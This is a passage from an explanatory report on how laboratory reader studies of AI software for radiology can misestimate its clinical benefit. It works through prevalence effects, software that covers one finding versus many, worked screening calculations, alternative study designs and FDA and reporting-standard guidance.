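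Stable results for two kinds of image also don't guarantee stable results for AI marks, because the marks are right less often when disease is rare. In Klein and colleagues' 3D calcification trials, about one box in 11 was on a target. With the same software, that would fall to roughly one box in 1,000 if only 5 women in 1,000 had a calcification to find.

### Which limits change the benefit of AI?

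The table applies the interaction argument to six common limits of laboratory studies. "Too large" means the study would probably overstate the benefit of AI in the clinic.

| Limit | Likely effect on reading without AI | Likely effect on the measured benefit of AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Readers find more than they would in the clinic | Too small for software that covers many findings; too large for software that covers one, if all findings count | Strong for unaided reading; indirect for AI |
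| Single target | Readers find more, because no other abnormality interferes | Probably too small if the software marks everything; uncertain if it marks one finding | Good for unaided reading, though the effect varies with the type of image; a few small studies for AI |
| High prevalence | Readers call more cases abnormal, sick and healthy; the AUC changes little | Either direction: marks are right more often, but readers have fewer misses to correct | Strong for the criterion; weak for AI |
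| Non-expert readers | Usually worse, though they share some kinds of miss with radiologists | Often too large | Moderate for shared misses; mixed for AI |
| Missing earlier images or history | More false alarms | Too large for software that prevents false alarms; uncertain for software that finds lesions | Moderate for unaided reading; very little for AI |
| No clinical consequences | Probably more false alarms | Unknown | Weak, because other differences nearly always come with it |

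The evidence on unaided reading is better than the evidence on reading with AI in every row. Researchers have spent decades measuring how prevalence or a second lesion affects readers but have rarely varied these conditions with and without AI in the same experiment. Most entries in the third column are therefore inferences.

*Mammography to tomosynthesis* defends experiments with students on the grounds that psychologists have used simple displays and untrained searchers to study rare targets and satisfaction of search, and reached conclusions that matter in radiology. That is a fair reason to use students to learn why people miss things, but it doesn't show that students gain as much from AI as specialists do. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review, describes a chest X-ray study by Sung and colleagues in which AI raised the share of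 lesions found by 7 percentage points among residents and 8 among general radiologists. Specialists in chest imaging gained only 3 points, which could have been chance. They also had the least room to improve, because they found 86% of lesions without AI.

Studies that leave out earlier images can exaggerate the value of software that prevents false alarms and make software that finds lesions look worse than it is. If lesion-finding software marks a harmless spot, a radiologist with the earlier images can dismiss the mark immediately, but a study reader without them may call the woman back for more tests.

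The effect of small software details can also depend on a study's conditions. *The message matters* reports that changing the software's recommendations affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare. A result for one way of presenting AI output may not hold for another, even if both use the same algorithm.

### Software for one finding and software for many

Not knowing which abnormality to expect can make AI more or less valuable to a reader, depending on what the software covers. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have a lung nodule and 100 have some other serious finding. In a single-target experiment, radiologists who look only for nodules find 80 of the 100. In ordinary reading, they must look for other findings too, and they find 70 of the nodules and 60 of the other findings. The example assumes that the software always prevents half of the misses it covers.

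| | Nodules found | Other findings found | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target experiment, no AI | 80 | Not tested | |
| Single-target experiment, nodule AI | 90 | Not tested | |
| Ordinary reading, no AI | 70 | 60 | 65% |
| Ordinary reading, nodule AI | 85 | 60 | 72.5% |
| Ordinary reading, AI for both | 85 | 80 | 82.5% |

The experiment measures a gain of 10 percentage points. In ordinary reading, the broad software adds 17.5 points overall and the nodule software only 7.5. For nodules alone, however, the nodule software adds 15 points, more than in the experiment, because readers who are also thinking about other things miss more nodules. The experiment therefore understates the value of the nodule software if only nodules count, and overstates it if other findings count too.

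The nodule software's boxes could also draw radiologists' attention away from the rest of the scan. If radiologists then missed 15 more of the other findings, the software's benefit would disappear. Schartz and colleagues found no increase in other missed findings when they marked nodules on chest CT, but their experiment was small.

Studies of real software are consistent with the idea that broad coverage helps, but they do not prove it. The systematic review also describes a test by Nam and colleagues of software for ten chest abnormalities. With the software, radiologists' accuracy rose from 29% to 71% on critical cases, from 78% to 83% on urgent ones and from 91% to 94% on normal ones. They also read critical cases much faster, though they spent longer on normal ones. The test did not include a single-abnormality version of the software, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from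 broad coverage.

*Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists* reports a test of software for finding brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, in patients who had already had a bleed. An experienced neuroradiologist found 91% of the aneurysms and missed 11 that were additional to a patient's main one. The software found 86% overall, including 8 of those 11, so it could help with patients who have several aneurysms even though it was less accurate than the neuroradiologist. However, it could have added at most 8 aneurysms to the neuroradiologist's total, and early predictions for computer-aided detection (CAD) based on the same kind of count were much too high.

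### From 16 students to 1,000 screened women

It is tempting to turn a laboratory result into a number of patients. The table takes the students' hit and false alarm rates for calcifications in 3D stacks and applies them to 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5 × 0.714 = 3.6 | 5 × 0.892 = 4.5 |
| False alarms | 995 × 0.146 = 145 | 995 × 0.127 = 126 |

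The software would find about 0.9 more cancers and spare 19 women a false alarm. The false-alarm figure is not very reliable even for the students, because the change in their false alarms could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.68).

The number of extra cancers depends on assumptions that the experiment can't test. Each row below makes one change to the original calculation, except the last, which adds to the change in the row above it.

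| Assumption | Extra cancers detected per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| Students' rates, 5 cancers per 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 2 cancers per 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 6.6 cancers per 1,000, as in US tomosynthesis screening | 1.2 |
| A stricter criterion, with false alarms at 8% with and without AI | 1.3 |
| The 2D view already prevents half of the students' misses | 0.4 |
| The 2D view prevents the same misses as AI would | About 0 |
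| Radiologists miss 12.6% of cancers, as in US screening | 0.4 |
| As above, but AI helps with only a third of cancers | 0.1 |

The row with a stricter criterion uses the bell-curve model. The students' rates imply a d′ of about 1.6 without AI and 2.4 with it. If readers in both conditions became strict enough to raise false alarms on only 8% of healthy women, they would find 58% of cancers without AI and 83% with it. The gain would be larger than in the experiment because stricter readers miss more cancers, which leaves more for the software to correct. This assumes they don't also become less willing to trust the boxes.

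In the rows for radiologists and for the 2D view that prevents half of the misses, AI removes about 62% of the remaining misses, the same share as for the students. Radiologists start with fewer misses, so the same share amounts to fewer cancers. The 12.6% already includes any help they get from the 2D view, so subtracting that help again would count it twice. The figure of a third is invented, but some such reduction is necessary because the experiment involved searching for a single speck, and radiologists mostly look for other things.

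The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because its inputs come from an artificial task. Klein and colleagues chose how visible the specks were, and giving a confidence rating differs from recalling a woman for tests.

The German screening study found a similar gain, about one cancer per 1,000, but it used different software and included every type of cancer. The match is a coincidence and is not evidence that the students' results apply to radiologists.

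### Studies that come closer to the clinic

Researchers can remove some of these limits without leaving the laboratory. The simplest improvement is to stop telling readers what to look for. Readers would report anything important, and the cases would include serious findings that the software doesn't cover. This requires more cases. To estimate sensitivity for ten abnormalities, with 50 examples of each, researchers need 500 abnormal patients instead of the 50 they would need for one. Readers would still know they were in a study, and they would soon learn that disease was common in it.

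Cases with several lesions, scored by free response, show whether AI helps readers find every lesion or just the most obvious one. Researchers must first establish where every lesion is, which can be difficult when no surgeon removed them. Different measures can also give different results. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists looked for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, and the software alone detected 71% of the tumours. When the researchers counted only the lesions that readers suspected were cancer, AI raised the radiologists' sensitivity without lowering specificity. But the free-response score was similar with and without AI. The researchers suggest that AI prompted readers to keep looking after finding an obvious tumour. A paired design like Berbaum's, which compares each scan with and without the obvious tumour, would test that better.

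Laboratory studies can use a lower prevalence too, but readers then spend more of their time on images without a target. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer, under seven conditions that varied the software's accuracy and whether people knew about it. With 12 cancers, one miss changes a person's miss rate by 8 percentage points. Even so, the 6% prevalence was about ten times that in screening, and the researchers chose cancers that untrained people could recognise once they looked at them.

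Inserting known cases into routine work removes the artificial setting. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert 100 cases into one hospital's workflow, and each radiologist saw about eight of them. To test AI this way, a hospital would have to show some of the cancers with AI marks and some without. If radiologists found about 70% of cancers, a comparison of 50 cancers read with AI against 50 read without it would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so it could detect only a very large benefit. The hospital would also have to remove the invented patients before anybody booked appointments for them. The inserted cancers might still be harder or easier to find than the usual ones.

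Hospitals can also run the software silently, so that it analyses every new examination but nobody sees the results. This shows how many false marks it produces on the hospital's own patients and scanners, at the real prevalence, with no risk to anyone. Researchers must follow the patients long enough to learn about cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. Silent running can rule out bad software, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the marks. With older CAD, for example, it would have revealed the number of false marks but not whether radiologists would ignore the correct ones.

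A randomised trial measures the benefit directly, because it includes the real prevalence, readers and consequences. Its main drawback is the number of women it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 cancers found per 1,000 women, a trial needs about 86,000 women in each group. Interval cancers are a better measure of whether screening missed something that mattered, but they are rarer, so confirming a fall of 12%, the size of the non-significant difference in the Swedish trial, would take nearly 600,000 women per group.

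Reader studies need far fewer readings than the trial to reach a given precision, because an enriched set gives every reader enough cancers to measure performance and several readers see each cancer. In one of their studies, Gallas and colleagues needed 2,390 readings to estimate the difference between film and digital images with a standard error of 0.025. The trial, which addressed a more relevant question, had 39,794 readings of women with dense breasts and a standard error of 0.035, even without accounting for the differences between radiologists.

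Researchers can reduce the size of a study in other ways. *Development of practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low-prevalence situations* (2019) describes six designs for use when disease is rare, which either test fewer patients or confirm the diagnosis in fewer of them. Each design has its own risk of bias. For instance, if researchers confirm the diagnosis only in patients with a suspicious result, they won't learn about the cancers that everyone missed.

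### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The FDA accepts enriched reader studies as evidence. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks suspicious places in medical images, describes them as a possible substitute for testing in the clinic, which may be impractical when disease is rare. The guidance isn't binding, but the regulations behind it require manufacturers of the kinds of software they cover to show that the product improves readers' performance in the patients it is meant for.

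In its guidance, the FDA warns that readers who sense a high prevalence in an enriched case set may change how they read, which could bias sensitivity, specificity and even the AUC. It also notes that readers may behave differently when no patient depends on them. The FDA allows manufacturers to add unusually difficult cases, known as stress testing, although this can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with difficult cases. It advises against choosing cases by how well the software did on them, because a manufacturer could then fill the set with lesions its product finds.

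To limit these problems, the FDA recommends that the cases and readers in a study resemble those expected in clinical use, and that manufacturers report results separately for different lesion types, lesion sizes, scanners and accompanying diseases. It generally prefers an AUC or a similar summary as the main result, reported alongside sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity should be based on an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient.

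Readers may also take less care over an unaided reading when they know a second look with AI marks will follow. The FDA suggests withholding the second look on a random share of cases and telling readers whether they will get one only after they have recorded their unaided answer. This uncertainty gives them a reason to take the first look seriously. The early clinical studies of CAD would have benefited from this precaution.

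Klein and colleagues' experiment was not meant to support a product, but comparing it with the FDA guidance shows how far it is from one that could. It had a suitable control condition, a balanced order and a statistical method that allowed for differences between readers and between cases. But the readers were students, the breasts were simulated, and hits were derived from ratings. The researchers left at least two weeks between readings of the same images, while the FDA recommends at least four.

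Reporting standards have a more modest purpose, which is to make researchers describe what they did. Different standards cover different stages of testing:

| Standard | Type of study |
|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients |
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols for trials |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials |

*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for STARD-AI, explains that such standards are needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic AI without AI-specific guidance, which made studies hard to judge and compare.

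DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline most relevant to how people use software. According to The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022), it has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should describe the patients and the users, how users got to know the system, how it fits into the clinical pathway, and how people and software interact. These details help a hospital judge whether its own radiologists and patients are similar enough for the result to apply. But even complete reporting would not make a study of students and simulated breasts more representative of radiologists and patients.

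### How much evidence a decision needs

Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, separates three things that a study of AI can establish. Technical validity is performance on a fixed set of data, workflow validity is how well the tool fits into daily work, and clinical validity is whether it changes treatment or outcomes. Navarro-Ballester argues that most studies stop at technical validity, and acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. Reader studies fall between technical and workflow validity, because they measure people using the software but do so outside their daily work.

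A researcher who wants to know why people miss specks in a stack of slices should use a single, known target. If observers might be looking for something else, or might have stopped after finding another lesion, the researcher couldn't tell which misses came from poor peripheral vision. Those limits make the experiment a good test of the mechanism but a poor guide to clinical accuracy. The experiment needs a follow-up with radiologists, but not 100,000 patients.

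A regulator deciding whether to clear a product needs evidence that radiologists read better with it, across the kinds of patients and scanners it will be used with. An enriched reader study can provide that evidence if the readers are radiologists, the cases are real, and readers have the earlier images and 2D views they would normally use. For software that covers one finding, the study should also include patients with other serious findings, because a product that improves nodule detection but makes radiologists worse at detecting everything else should not be cleared. Manufacturers have little reason to include such cases unless asked.

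Changing a screening programme requires more evidence. Its managers need to know how many women it will recall, how many cancers it will find, and how many of those cancers would have harmed anyone. Laboratory studies are worst at predicting absolute numbers like these. The evidence should be strongest when the programme plans to remove a safeguard, such as the second radiologist, because the remaining reader's mistakes are then less likely to be caught. Showing the software's marks to two radiologists after they have recorded their opinions is less risky, and a programme could reasonably try it after good reader studies and a silent run. Introducing the software at randomly chosen centres first would leave the other centres as a comparison group during the rollout.
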